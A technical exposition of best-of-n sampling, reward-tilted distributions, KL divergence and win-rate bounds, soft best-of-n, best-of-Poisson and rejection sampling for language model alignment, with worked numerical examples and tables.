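d_n(ε) = (1 − ε)^n · [log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)^n] · log( [1 − (1 − ε)^n] / ε )

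where ε is now the reference probability of the output that best-of-n returned. The expression treats this output as the top of the ranking, with an interval running from 1 − ε to 1. The second term is the exact contribution of that interval. The first term treats everything below it as continuous, as the original formula does. If ε is tiny, d_n(ε) reduces to log n − (n − 1)/n. For the coin, ε is one half whichever side comes up, and at n = 10 the estimator gives 0.687 nats, against a true value of 0.685.

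If ε is the probability of the best possible output, d_n(ε) is a proven upper bound on the divergence. An evaluator usually does not know that output, so the estimator uses the probability of the returned output instead and averages over many runs. Beirami and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that this average is also never below the true divergence, and tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical tests were consistent with it. They prove that the estimator always lies between zero and the original formula. Evaluators who need a guarantee can instead average log([1 − (1 − ε)^n]/ε), which provably never falls below the true divergence but overshoots by nearly one nat when all the outputs are rare.

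The estimator can need many runs before its average is accurate. In one of their artificial examples, a model has five outputs. The best has a probability of one in ten thousand, and the other four share the rest equally. At n = 1,000, best-of-n finds the rare output about 10% of the time. The estimator gives 5.91 nats on those runs and 1.39 on the others. The average is 1.82, which matches the true divergence to two decimal places, but a handful of runs could easily miss the rare output and give 1.39. The original formula gives 5.91 at this n.

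Beirami and colleagues also tested the estimator on Google's language model Gemma 2 9B, using four prompts from a public set of instructions. The tasks were to name the capital of France, turn a sentence into a yes/no question, explain the function of a computer motherboard and give three tips for staying healthy. The reward was the model's own log-probability for the answer. They compared the original formula and the new estimator with the proven bound based on the best output, using 100 samples to bound that output's probability. On the two prompts that left the model least room for variation, including the capital-city question, the formula was loose even at n of about 20, while the estimator stayed very close to the proven bound. Results were similar with a second reward that favored short answers.

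Beirami and colleagues describe the four prompts as cherry-picked, and the choice of reward also favors a large gap. Rewarding log-probability ranks the model's most likely answer first, where its interval contains as many of the winning points as possible. With a reward for unusual wording, the top-ranked answers would be rare and the formula would stay accurate up to a larger n. Still, the error on short factual questions can be large. If a model gives the top-ranked answer 80% of the time, best-of-20 has a divergence of at most log(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats, while the formula gives 2.05.

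### The win rate

The win rate of best-of-n is its chance of beating a fresh reference draw, with a tie counted as half a win. The n candidates and the opponent are n + 1 draws from the same distribution. If there are no ties, each is equally likely to be the best, so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1). Beirami and colleagues prove that this value is an upper bound when ties or duplicates occur. The shortfall is at most (n − 1)/2 times the probability that two draws coincide, and for large n it approaches half the probability of the best output. In the coin example, best-of-n almost always returns heads for large n, and the opponent also has heads half the time, so the win rate approaches 75% rather than 100%.

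Common outputs therefore lower both the divergence and the win rate. Eliminating n from the two formulas gives the divergence that best-of-n needs for a win rate w in the continuous case:

KL = log( w/(1 − w) ) + 1/w − 2

In the continuous case, a win rate of 90% requires a divergence of 1.31 nats, and 99% requires 3.61. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that best-of-n never does better than this curve on any model. The coin is consistent with the conjecture. At its limiting divergence of 0.693 nats, the continuous case gives a win rate of about 81%, while the coin reaches only 75%.

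The win rate is an average, but Mroueh shows that the reward under best-of-n is also at least as high as the reference model's at every quantile. Its worst 5% of outputs, for instance, score no lower than the reference model's worst 5%. This holds only for the reward used in the ranking, not for true quality.

### Continuous outputs and other divergences

Beirami and colleagues' proof covers only models with finitely many outputs, so it excludes image generators and other models with continuous outputs. Mroueh removes this restriction with a proof that uses exponential random variables in place of uniform points. A reward with any distribution can be written as an increasing function of an exponential variable, so the best reward among n draws is the same function applied to the maximum of n exponentials. The KL divergence between this maximum and a single exponential is exactly log n − (n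 − 1)/n, and the data processing inequality again turns the equality into an upper bound.

The proof also allows several outputs to share a reward, provided that the same random rule can recover the distribution of outputs from the distribution of rewards for both the reference model and best-of-n. Breaking ties at random satisfies this condition. Mroueh also gives conditions for exact equality: there are infinitely many outputs, each has a distinct reward, and the cumulative distribution of rewards is continuous and strictly increasing.

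The same argument applies to other measures of departure, including the Rényi divergences, a family indexed by a number α:

D_α(μ‖π_ref) = 1/(α − 1) · log Σ_y μ(y)^α · π_ref(y)^(1−α)

A larger α gives more weight to outputs that the sampler amplifies strongly. For best-of-n, Mroueh's bound is

D_α ≤ 1/(α − 1) · log( n^α / (α(n − 1) + 1) )

Several measures from the previous section are special cases of D_α. As α approaches 1, D_α becomes the KL divergence. At α = 2 it is the log of the average amplification, and as α goes to infinity it becomes the log of the maximum amplification.

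| Order α | Equivalent measure | Bound at n = 10 (nats) | Bound at n = 100 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | | 1.11 | 3.24 |
| 1 | KL divergence | 1.40 | 3.62 |
| 2 | log of average amplification | 1.66 | 3.92 |
| ∞ | log of maximum amplification | 2.30 | 4.61 |

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is a fair summary of the whole family of Rényi divergences, since even the largest is less than one nat above it. The password policy matches best-of-10 in KL divergence, but its Rényi divergence is 9.7 nats at α = 2 and 11.8 nats at α = ∞.

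The KL divergence between best-of-n and the reference model is much larger when its arguments are reversed. Mroueh's bound for this direction is n − 1 − log n, which is 6.7 nats at n = 10 and 94 at n = 100. It grows almost in proportion to n because best-of-n nearly eliminates low-ranking outputs. The reference model produces an output from the bottom half of the ranking half the time, but best-of-100 does so with probability 2^(−100). This loss barely affects the divergence in the usual direction, so a small value there does not mean that best-of-n has preserved the reference model's variety.

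### The cost of a nat in samples

For n above about ten, the formula is close to log n − 1, so reaching a divergence of K nats takes about e^(K+1) draws. Each further nat requires about 2.7 times as many draws, and doubling the number of draws adds at most 0.69 nats.

| Target divergence (nats) | Approximate number of draws |
|---|---|
| 3 | 55 |
| 5 | 400 |
| 10 | 60,000 |
| 20 | 1.3 billion |

The formula is an upper bound, so these are the fewest draws that could suffice. When individual outputs have high probability or rewards tie, a target divergence may take many more draws or be unreachable, as one nat is in the coin example. The limits apply to a single choice among complete outputs, whereas a procedure that chooses among n continuations every few tokens can accumulate divergence with each choice.

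In practice, useful improvements often need only a few nats of KL divergence. OpenAI reports that for WebGPT, a model that answers questions by browsing the web, choosing the best of four answers significantly increased how often people preferred the result, with a divergence of at most 0.64 nats. Best-of-64, at no more than 3.2 nats, outperformed the version OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because the model could visit many more websites over 64 attempts. OpenAI found best-of-n more efficient per nat than reinforcement learning when the KL budget is small. To move much further from the reference model, it typically used reinforcement learning, which doesn't require exponentially more compute as the divergence grows.

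## When best-of-n matches the tilted distribution

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the outputs, while the tilt depends on the differences between their rewards, so no single formula can convert n into λ. A conversion is possible once the distribution of rewards is fixed, and for some reward distributions best-of-n matches the tilted distribution closely or even exactly.

### Best-of-10 on the percentile scale

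In the percentile example, best-of-10 has the density 10u⁹, a mean of 10/11 and a KL divergence of 1.403 nats. The tilt with the same mean satisfies

1/λ − 1/(e^λ − 1) = 1/11

The second term is only about 0.00002, so λ is almost exactly 11. The KL divergence of a percentile tilt from the reference model is

KL = λ · mean − log( (e^λ − 1)/λ )

which gives 1.398 nats. The two samplers have the same expected reward, so the excess of 0.005 nats is also the KL divergence of best-of-10 from the tilt.

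The same reasoning works for other values of n. The mean of best-of-n is 1/(n + 1) below 1, and the mean of the tilt is about 1/λ below 1, so n draws correspond to a weight of roughly λ = n + 1. For large n, the excess divergence is about 1/(2n²). The match is looser at small n, where best-of-2 corresponds to λ = 2.15 and best-of-3 to λ = 3.59. The excess is largest at n = 3, where it is 0.023 nats.

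The densities are similar because u^(n−1) equals exp((n − 1) log u), and log u is close to u − 1 near the top of the ranking. They differ most at the bottom, where log u goes to minus infinity. The λ = 11 tilt returns an output from the lower half of the ranking 0.41% of the time, compared with 0.10% for best-of-10.

### Near-optimal win rates from different distributions

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* shows that the win rate of best-of-n is always within one percentage point of the highest possible at the same KL divergence. The percentile tilt achieves this maximum. The gap is largest at n = 2, where best-of-2 wins 66.7% of comparisons and the tilt with the same divergence wins 67.6%. At n = 10 the gap is about 0.04 percentage points.

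The paper also makes a practical argument for best-of-n, which does not require estimating the KL divergence from samples. Training with a KL penalty does require this estimate and may exploit errors in it. In the paper's experiments, response lengths also varied widely in ways that the estimated KL did not reflect.

Best-of-n can have a near-optimal win rate and still return different outputs from the tilt. Beirami and colleagues demonstrate this with the three-answer model from the previous section, whose probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 from worst to best. They define the calibrated reward of an answer as the average of F and F⁻, the midpoint of the answer's interval in the ranking. The calibrated rewards are 0.15, 0.60 and 0.95. The paper prints 0.3, 0.75 and 0.95, which cannot be right. The average calibrated reward under the reference model is the model's win rate against itself,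 which must be 0.5, but the printed values average 0.635.

With the corrected rewards, the tilt that matches the win rate of best-of-4 has λ = 4.08:

| | Reference model | Best-of-4 | Tilt, λ = 4.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst answer | 30% | 0.8% | 4.5% |
| Middle answer | 60% | 64.8% | 56.4% |
| Best answer | 10% | 34.4% | 39.1% |
| Win rate | 50% | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 0.445 | 0.413 |

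The tilt returns the worst answer more than five times as often as best-of-4, but it also returns the best answer more often. At a KL divergence of 0.445 nats, the tilt wins 72.4% of comparisons and best-of-4 wins 71.7%, so the two samplers are hard to tell apart on a plot of win rate against KL divergence. Such a plot doesn't show how often each sampler returns the worst answer, which is the most important difference if that answer is harmful rather than merely dull.

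### Raw rewards and outliers

Most designers apply the tilt to raw rewards rather than percentiles, which changes the correspondence between n and λ. Suppose the reference model's rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The tilt raises the mean reward by λ, so the equivalent weight of best-of-n is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. The table compares normal rewards with the percentile scale. The excess KL is the KL divergence of best-of-n from the tilt with the same expected reward.

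| n | Equivalent λ, percentiles | Excess KL (nats) | Equivalent λ, normal rewards | Excess KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 | 0.020 | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.005 | 1.54 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 101 | 0.00005 | 2.51 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | under 0.000001 | 3.24 | 0.66 |

For standard normal rewards, the equivalent weight grows only about as fast as √(2 log n). A weight of 5 corresponds to about two million draws, compared with about four on the percentile scale. The match also gets worse as n grows, because the standard deviation of the rewards stays at 1 under the tilt but shrinks under best-of-n.

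A few outliers can have an even larger effect. Suppose each output's reward is its percentile, on a scale from 0 to 1, except that the top 0.1% of outputs have a reward of 2. The ranking is essentially unchanged, so best-of-10 still returns an outlier only 1% of the time. The λ = 11 tilt, which matched best-of-10 before, now returns one more than 99% of the time. The tilt that matches the expected reward of best-of-10 now has λ = 3.7, returns an outlier 13% of the time and has a divergence of 0.89 nats from the reference model. Best-of-10 is therefore 0.51 nats from its equivalent tilt, about a hundred times as far as before.

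*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives a similar example with three outputs, whose probabilities are 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and whose rewards are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-10 returns them 6%, 54% and 40% of the time, while the tilt with the same expected reward returns them 36%, 17% and 47% of the time. Compared with the tilt, best-of-10 mostly moves probability from the lowest-reward output to the middle one, which raises the expected reward very little. Its KL divergence from the original distribution is 1.23 nats, compared with 0.76 for the tilt. In this example, best-of-n comes close to the best possible trade-off between reward and KL only when n is about 50, at which point it returns the highest-reward output 92% of the time.

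### When the two distributions are identical

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* gives the exact condition for equality when independent draws never have tied rewards. Let F be the cumulative distribution of the reward under the reference model. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an output with reward r by n·F(r)^(n−1), and the tilt multiplies it by exp(λr)/Z. Setting these equal and solving for F gives

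F(r) = exp( λ(r − b)/(n − 1) ) for r ≤ b, and F(r) = 1 above b

where b is the highest possible reward. The shortfall b − r must therefore follow an exponential distribution with mean (n − 1)/λ. In such a model the best rewards are the most common, and ever worse ones become exponentially rarer.

If a model's rewards have this shape with a mean shortfall of s, equality holds at every n, with λ = (n − 1)/s. The reward log u has this shape with s = 1, so best-of-n is always an exact tilt of the log-percentile, with weight n − 1. For any other reward, the match depends on how close the reward is to a linear function of log u over the outputs that best-of-n is likely to return. Normally distributed rewards do not follow such a function closely, because they have no maximum.

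With finitely many outputs, best-of-n can differ slightly from the tilted distribution even when the reward has the right form. For d equally likely outputs and n of at least 4, the paper proves that the divergence between the two is about n/(8(n − 2)d²) nats. At n = 10 and d = 100, that is about 0.00002 nats.

The no-ties condition excludes 0/1 rewards, where best-of-n is also an exact tilt, for a simpler reason. Neither procedure changes the relative probabilities of the successful outputs, or of the failed ones, so both are determined by their success rate. If the reference model succeeds with probability p, the weight that matches best-of-n satisfies

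e^λ = [ (1 − p)^(−n) − 1 ] · (1 − p)/p

If each draw succeeds with probability p = 0.1, best-of-10 succeeds 65% of the time and matches the tilted distribution with λ = 2.8. When success is rare and n is well below 1/p, the matching λ is close to log n. For ten draws, λ is therefore about 2.3 on a rare 0/1 reward, compared with 11 on percentiles and 1.5 on standard normal rewards.

### Long outputs

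A separate line of work asks whether the two samplers agree on long outputs, whatever the shape of the token rewards. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, study a model that draws m tokens independently from one distribution, with a reward that is the sum of separate token rewards. They compare best-of-n, with n = exp(mδ), to the tilt whose KL divergence from the reference model is mδ nats, or δ per token. They prove that

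(1/m) · KL(best-of-n ‖ tilt) → 0 as m grows

The proof relies on counting how often each token appears. In this setting the tilt also draws tokens independently, but from a tilted token distribution. An ordinary draw has the token frequencies of that tilted distribution with probability roughly exp(−mδ), so exp(mδ) draws should include about one such output and are very unlikely to include one with a noticeably higher reward. The winner therefore has nearly the same token frequencies as a typical output from the tilt. In a three-token example with m = 10, the average frequencies under best-of-3 were already very close to the tilted ones.

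The full distributions still differ because best-of-n does not keep the tokens independent. Yang and colleagues work through a case with two tokens and n = 2. Best-of-2 puts the highest-reward token in any given position 33.4% of the time. It puts that token in both positions 7.8% of the time, compared with the 11.2% expected if the positions were independent.

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* extends the theorem to Markov sequences, in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, with a reward that adds up over neighboring contexts. As before, the required number of draws is exp(mδ) and the convergence is per token. This is closer to how language models write, but the proof needs the frequencies of transitions between contexts to converge. With a vocabulary of 50,000, even a three-token context has more than 10^14 possible values, so no real output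 is long enough for that.

The number of draws is a more immediate obstacle. At 0.01 nats per token, a 1,000-token answer requires e^10, or about 22,000 draws, and at 0.1 nats per token, e^100. The theorem doesn't cover a fixed n with increasingly long outputs, because δ then shrinks to zero. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* shows how little a fixed n achieves in the independent-token model. If each token's reward lies between 0 and 1, best-of-n rarely raises the average reward per token by more than about √(log n/(2m)), which is about 0.06 for 1,000 draws of 1,000 tokens.

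Additivity is also a strong assumption. It nearly holds for a penalty on repeated phrases or a count of offensive words, but not for the correctness of a proof, since one wrong step can make the rest worthless.

Convergence per token is much weaker than convergence of the whole distribution. Yang and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the two distributions must be close in KL divergence, but their theorem allows the total divergence to grow, as long as it grows more slowly than m. It does grow when token rewards are normally distributed, because the total reward of the best draw stays within a range of roughly constant width, while the total reward under the tilt has a standard deviation proportional to √m. The divergence between the two samplers then grows like half the logarithm of m. At 1,000 tokens and 0.01 nats per token, this divergence is a little under one nat in total, or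 less than 0.001 nats per token.

Yang and colleagues also ran small numerical tests on cases their theorem doesn't cover, using randomly generated models and rewards. With more than 1,000 possible outputs, the divergence between best-of-n and the tilt stayed below 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outputs, it stayed below 0.5 nats. The choice of rewards may explain the first result. Each reward was the log of a random probability, and if those probabilities came from uniform random numbers, the rewards had almost exactly the exponential shape that makes the two samplers equal.

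### Soft best-of-n

Since best-of-n discards the sizes of the rewards, one repair is to put them back into the final choice. The softened procedure from the previous section, known as soft best-of-n, returns the i-th of its n draws with probability

exp(λ r(y_i)) / Σ_j exp(λ r(y_j))

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* analyzes this procedure, but its λ is the reciprocal of the λ used here. In this report's notation, λ = 0 gives an ordinary sample from the reference model, and raising λ with n fixed leads to best-of-n. As n grows with λ fixed, the output's distribution approaches the tilted distribution, because the average of exp(λr) over the draws approaches the normalizing constant Z.

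The paper proves a bound on the remaining error. In terms of the tilt's average amplification C, the bound is

KL(π_λ ‖ soft best-of-n) ≤ log( 1 + (C − 1)/n )

For rewards between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is at most sinh²(λ/2)/n, whatever the reference model, so any λ up to log(1 + 4nε) keeps the error below ε nats. With a tolerance of 0.1 nats, 100 draws are enough for λ = 3.7 and 1,000 draws for λ = 6.0. Each tenfold increase in n adds only about 2.3 to the λ this bound allows.

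The worst case arises when only a tiny share of outputs has a high reward, and other cases can need far fewer draws. On the percentile scale, C is close to λ/2 for large λ. At λ = 11, 43 draws guarantee an error below 0.1 nats, while the worst-case bound requires about 150,000. For long outputs with independent tokens and additive rewards, C is a product of one factor per token, so the number of draws needed still grows exponentially with length, even when the choice among them is softened. If each factor is 1.01, C is about 21,000 for 1,000 tokens, and the bound requires about 200,000 draws for the same accuracy.

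For bounded rewards, the KL divergence falls faster than the 1/n rate that the paper presents as the best possible. For example, if a fair coin has a reward of 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and e^λ = 3, the tilted distribution gives heads 75% of the time. Soft best-of-n gives heads 62.5% of the time at n = 2, 69.4% at n = 4 and 72.4% at n = 8, so the error in the probability roughly halves each time n doubles. KL divergence is proportional to the square of a small error, so it falls like 1/n². At n = 100 it is about 0.00001 nats, while the bound gives 0.0025.

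*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, published at ICLR in 2026, bounds the KL divergence of soft best-of-n from the reference model, for rewards between 0 and R, by

log( n / (1 + (n − 1)·e^(−λR)) )

The expression inside the logarithm also limits the amplification. It never exceeds n, the limit for best-of-n, or e^(λR), the limit for the tilt. With n = 100 and λR = 5, it is 60, compared with 100 and 148. In the percentile example with n = 10 and λ = 11, best-of-10 and the tilt have the same mean. Soft best-of-10 has a lower mean because it sometimes selects a draw other than the best of the ten.

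Softening can help when the reward is unreliable. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* reports an experiment with a small language model and a weak reward model, in which the quality of best-of-n outputs declined at large n and softening reduced the decline. However, softening adds a second setting, λ, and Khalaf and colleagues point out that n and λ can be hard to set together in practice.

### Best-of-Poisson

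Khalaf and colleagues propose a procedure with a single setting, μ. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with the result as n. The average number of draws is μ + 1. Averaging the density n·u^(n−1) over the random n gives

(μu + 1) · e^(μ(u − 1)) for u between 0 and 1

The exponential factor is that of a percentile tilt with weight μ, and the factor μu + 1 changes slowly near the top. The mean percentile is

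1 − 1/μ + (1 − e^(−μ))/μ²

To reach the mean of best-of-10, μ has to be 9.89:

| Sampler | Mean percentile | KL divergence (nats) | Outputs from the lower half | Maximum amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 0.909 | 1.4026 | 0.10% | 10 |
| Best-of-Poisson, μ = 9.89 | 0.909 | 1.3980 | 0.36% | 10.9 |
| Tilt, λ = 11 | 0.909 | 1.3979 | 0.41% | 11 |

Randomizing n corrects the main difference between best-of-n and the percentile tilt. A small n makes a low-ranking output more likely, which restores most of the probability that a fixed n removes from the bottom of the ranking. Khalaf and colleagues report that the excess KL over the tilt with the same mean stays below 0.007 nats for every μ. Their formulas give a smaller maximum, about 0.0007 nats near μ = 3, compared with 0.023 nats for best-of-n.

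Because μ can be any positive number, best-of-Poisson can also produce divergences below 0.19 nats, the smallest that best-of-n can reach without ties. However, the compute per prompt is unpredictable because n varies between calls.

Best-of-Poisson still uses only the ranking, so it accurately approximates the percentile tilt, not a tilt on raw rewards. In the earlier example with outliers, it is about half a nat from the raw-reward tilt with the same expected reward, almost as far as best-of-10. Soft best-of-n can approach the raw-reward tilt, but only with enough draws to include some of the outliers, which appear once in a thousand draws.

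## Rejection sampling

A rejection sampler draws outputs until one passes a test, and the test determines the distribution of the accepted outputs. The name is used for three procedures. Accept-reject sampling accepts each output with a probability that depends on its reward, and samples exactly from the reward-tilted distribution. Threshold sampling redraws until the reward reaches a fixed threshold. Some papers from AI labs also use "rejection sampling" to mean fine-tuning a model on the highest-scoring outputs in a batch.

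### Exact accept-reject

Let r_max be the highest possible reward. The procedure draws y from the reference model and accepts it with probability exp(λ(r(y) − r_max)). Otherwise it discards y and draws again. The probability that one attempt both produces y and accepts it is

π_ref(y) · exp(λ r(y)) · exp(−λ r_max)

The last factor is the same for every output, so it cancels when we condition on acceptance, and the accepted outputs follow the tilted distribution exactly. Summing the expression over all outputs gives an acceptance rate of Z(λ) · exp(−λ r_max). Attempts are independent, so the expected number of draws is the reciprocal:

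exp(λ r_max) / Z(λ)

The expected number of draws per accepted sample equals π_λ(y)/π_ref(y) for a top-scoring output, which is the largest factor by which the tilt raises any output's probability. Rejection sampling doesn't require computing Z or a value function. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) uses it as a building block for drawing exact samples from tilted distributions.

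In the percentile example at λ = 11, the maximum amplification is almost exactly 11, so accept-reject needs 11 draws on average to produce an exact sample, and about one run in a hundred needs more than 48. Best-of-10 always uses 10 draws, and its distribution is only 0.005 nats from the tilted one.

Rejection sampling stays exact if any upper bound on the reward replaces r_max, but a bound that is too high by c multiplies the expected number of draws by e^(λc). On the percentile scale with λ = 11, using a bound of 2 instead of 1 raises the expected number of draws from 11 to about 660,000.

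Sometimes a designer can build the bound into the reward. Dandapanthula and colleagues do this in envelope sampling, a method for choosing which outputs experts should label before a surrogate reward is corrected. They start from a model already optimized against the surrogate and add a bonus, between 0 and a limit S, that favors the model's less likely outputs. Accepting each draw with probability exp(λ(bonus − S)) samples their target exactly and takes at most e^(λS) draws per accepted output on average. When that is too many, they propose fine-tuning with the bonus added to the reward.

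### Redrawing until the reward clears a bar

Suppose a fraction w of the reference model's outputs meet the threshold. Redrawing until one does samples from the reference distribution conditioned on that event. As in OpenAI's earlier example, the KL divergence of this conditional distribution from the reference model is log(1/w), and the expected number of draws is 1/w. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses such a sampler to find useful points in a model's reasoning, running a lightweight check on every draw and heavier computations only on the draws that pass.

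The number of draws also provides an estimate of the divergence when w is unknown. If the first passing output is draw number T, compute

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(T − 1)

or zero if T = 1. The term 1/k appears exactly when the first k draws all fail, which has probability (1 − w)^k. The expected value is therefore the sum of (1 − w)^k / k over all k, which is the series for log(1/w). This harmonic-number estimator is unbiased, and its standard deviation never exceeds 1.28 nats, however small w is. An average over 100 prompts, with one output each, has a standard error of at most 0.13 nats due to the randomness of the draws.

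The simpler calculation, taking the log of the average number of draws, overestimates the average divergence when pass rates differ between prompts. If half the prompts have a pass rate of 1/2 and the other half 1/1,000, the average divergence is 3.8 nats, but the log of the average number of draws is 6.2 nats.

If the bar is set at a percentile, threshold sampling is the quantilizer described earlier, with q = w. Its mean percentile is 1 − w/2, which equals that of best-of-10 when w = 2/11 and the bar is at about the 82nd percentile. The three samplers below all have a mean percentile of 0.909.

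| Sampler | Average draws | KL (nats) | Maximum amplification | Outputs below the bar | Outputs in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept-reject, λ = 11 | 11 | 1.398 | 11 | 13.5% | 10.4% |
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 1.403 | 10 | 13.4% | 9.6% |
| Threshold, w = 2/11 | 5.5 | 1.705 | 5.5 | 0% | 5.5% |

Threshold sampling reaches the same mean reward with half the draws and half the amplification, but its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.3 nats higher. It never returns an output with a reward below the threshold and doesn't distinguish between outputs above it.

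*Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) proves that tilting with a finite weight cannot guarantee a minimum reward. A finite weight can reduce an output's probability but never to zero. In the percentile example, keeping all but 1% of outputs above the 82nd percentile takes a weight of about 25, and so about 25 draws per output. Rejecting every output below that percentile guarantees the minimum and takes only 5.5 draws per output.

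### Fine-tuning on selected samples

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* that papers on learning from human feedback usually use "rejection sampling" in a different sense. In Anthropic's work on a helpful and harmless assistant and in Meta's Llama 2, for example, the term means drawing N outputs, scoring them with a reward model and keeping the best one or the best k. The developers then train the model on these outputs.

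If the developers keep only the best output per prompt and training reproduces the selected data perfectly, the new model samples from the best-of-n distribution. Keeping the best k of N outputs shifts the model less. Any given output is then at most N/k times as likely as under the reference model, and for large batches the distribution approaches threshold sampling with w = k/N. On the percentile scale, the best 8 of 64 have a mean of 0.93 and a KL divergence of at most log 8, or 2.08 nats, while best-of-64 has a mean of 0.985 and a divergence of 3.17 nats. Repeating the selection and training moves the model further (described in the section on reinforcement learning).

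Liu and colleagues argue that keeping only the top outputs relies too heavily on the reward model, so they choose the training data by accept-reject. For each prompt, they draw 64 candidates and select 8 with probabilities that depend on exp(λr). A reward model then labels pairs of the selected outputs, and the language model trains on those comparisons. At λ = 0 the reward has no effect on the selection, and as λ goes to infinity the method keeps only the top 8. Their main experiments use λ = 2. They report better results than with two existing preference-training methods, as judged by reward models, language models and human raters.

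The selected data still differ from samples of the tilted distribution. Each candidate can be selected only once, so an output's probability of being drawn at random from the selected 8 is at most eight times its probability under the distribution that produced the candidates, whatever the value of λ. That distribution also differs slightly from the original model's, because Liu and colleagues sample candidates at a temperature of 0.7 and only from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, which favors the model's more probable outputs before any reward is applied.

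### When the guess for r_max is too low

Accept-reject requires an upper bound on the reward, and designers often have to guess one. Liu and colleagues use the highest reward among the candidates not yet accepted, and prove that their method is correct only as the number of candidates goes to infinity.

Suppose the guess b is below r_max. The formula then asks for an acceptance probability above 1 for any output with a reward above b, and the procedure can only accept such an output every time. The accepted outputs follow

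π_ref(y) · exp(λ · min(r(y), b)), rescaled to sum to one

This is still an exact tilt, but with the reward capped at b. Huang and colleagues describe the same distribution as the target with its ratio to π_ref capped at some M, which makes it proportional to min(π_λ(y), M·π_ref(y)).

In the percentile example, if the designer uses the best of ten draws as the guess b, it will be about 10/11 on average. With b = 10/11 and λ = 11, the sampler needs only 5.5 draws on average, but its mean percentile falls from 0.909 to 0.886, and its equivalent weight is 8.8 rather than the nominal 11.

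Normally distributed rewards have no maximum, so any guess at one is too low. If the rewards have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the exact tilt at λ = 3 has a mean reward of 3. The highest reward in 64 draws averages 2.34, and a sampler that uses 2.34 as b reaches a mean reward of only 2.04, so its equivalent weight is also 2.04.

The error is largest when the highest rewards are rare. In the earlier example, the reward is the percentile except for the top 0.1% of outputs, which have a reward of 2. At λ = 11, the exact tilt returns one of these outliers more than 99% of the time, and accept-reject needs about 1,000 draws per output. A batch of 64 draws has a 94% chance of containing no outliers. If a designer sets b to 1 after seeing such a batch, the sampler needs only 11 draws per output but returns an outlier about 1% of the time. The low b is harmful if the outliers are excellent answers,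 but helpful if their high rewards are errors.

Designers also deliberately set a low bound to save draws. *Jackpot* (2026) applies optimal budgeted rejection sampling to reinforcement learning in which one model generates the training text and another learns from it. The method accepts or rejects individual tokens so that the generated data better match the model being trained. For a chosen acceptance rate, its truncated rule gets as close to the target distribution as any acceptance rule can.

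### When the number of draws has a cap

A practical system cannot keep drawing forever. Suppose it stops after N rejections and returns one fresh draw from the reference model. If r_max is correct and the maximum amplification is M, all N draws fail with probability (1 − 1/M)^N, which is at most e^(−N/M). The result is a mixture of the tilted distribution and the unmodified reference model. At λ = 11 in the percentile example, it is as follows:

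| Cap on draws | Runs with no acceptance | Mean percentile | Total variation from the tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39% | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 25 | 9% | 0.87 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 0.9% | 0.906 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 0.007% | 0.909 | 0.00005 |

With only ten draws, best-of-10 is a much better approximation. Its total variation distance from the tilted distribution is 0.03, and its mean percentile is 0.909.

If the system reports failure instead of returning a fallback output, the accepted outputs for each prompt still follow the tilted distribution. However, failures are most common on prompts where the reference model rarely produces high-reward outputs, so a training set that omits failures will contain too few of those prompts.

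Rohatgi and colleagues analyze a version that estimates Z from a first batch of draws, so it doesn't need r_max. It instead needs a bound on the maximum amplification, and their proof requires that bound to be at least four times the true value. In the percentile example at λ = 11, they guarantee a total variation of at most 0.01 with a budget of about 2,100 draws, while accept-reject with a known r_max needs a cap of 49 draws to keep the failure rate below 1%.

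### Coverage and the number of draws

Huang and colleagues use two coefficients to measure how well the reference model covers a target. One is the average amplification C from earlier, and the other, the uniform coefficient, is the maximum amplification M. Higher values mean worse coverage.

Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, ask how many draws are necessary to get within a total variation distance ε of a target, using any rule for choosing one of the draws. Their lower bound starts from the fact that such a rule makes no output more than n times as likely. If the target needs more amplification than that, the rule must fall short by at least

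E_n = Σ_y max(0, π_λ(y) − n·π_ref(y))

For the percentile tilt at λ = 11, E_10 is 0.004, so no rule that selects from ten draws can get closer than that.

The upper bound comes from accept-reject with a truncation level M and a cap of N draws. Huang and colleagues adapt it to language models:

error ≤ E_M + ½ · exp( −N(1 − E_M)/M )

The first term measures the probability lost to truncation, and the second covers runs in which the sampler accepts nothing. More draws reduce only the second term. Raising M reduces the first but makes acceptance rarer.

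The number of draws that guarantees a given error depends on which measure of departure the designer can bound:

| Known bound | Sufficient draws, up to constants and log factors |
|---|---|
| Maximum amplification M | M · log(1/ε) |
| Average amplification C | C/ε |
| KL divergence K | exp(4K/ε) |

Block and Polyanskiy prove that the number of draws needed grows exponentially with KL in the worst case. Their lower bound implies that, at K = 1.40 nats and ε = 0.05, some target requires about 600,000 draws. They call their bounds essentially tight, but the constants in the exponent differ, and the number of draws they prove sufficient at the same values is about e^112.

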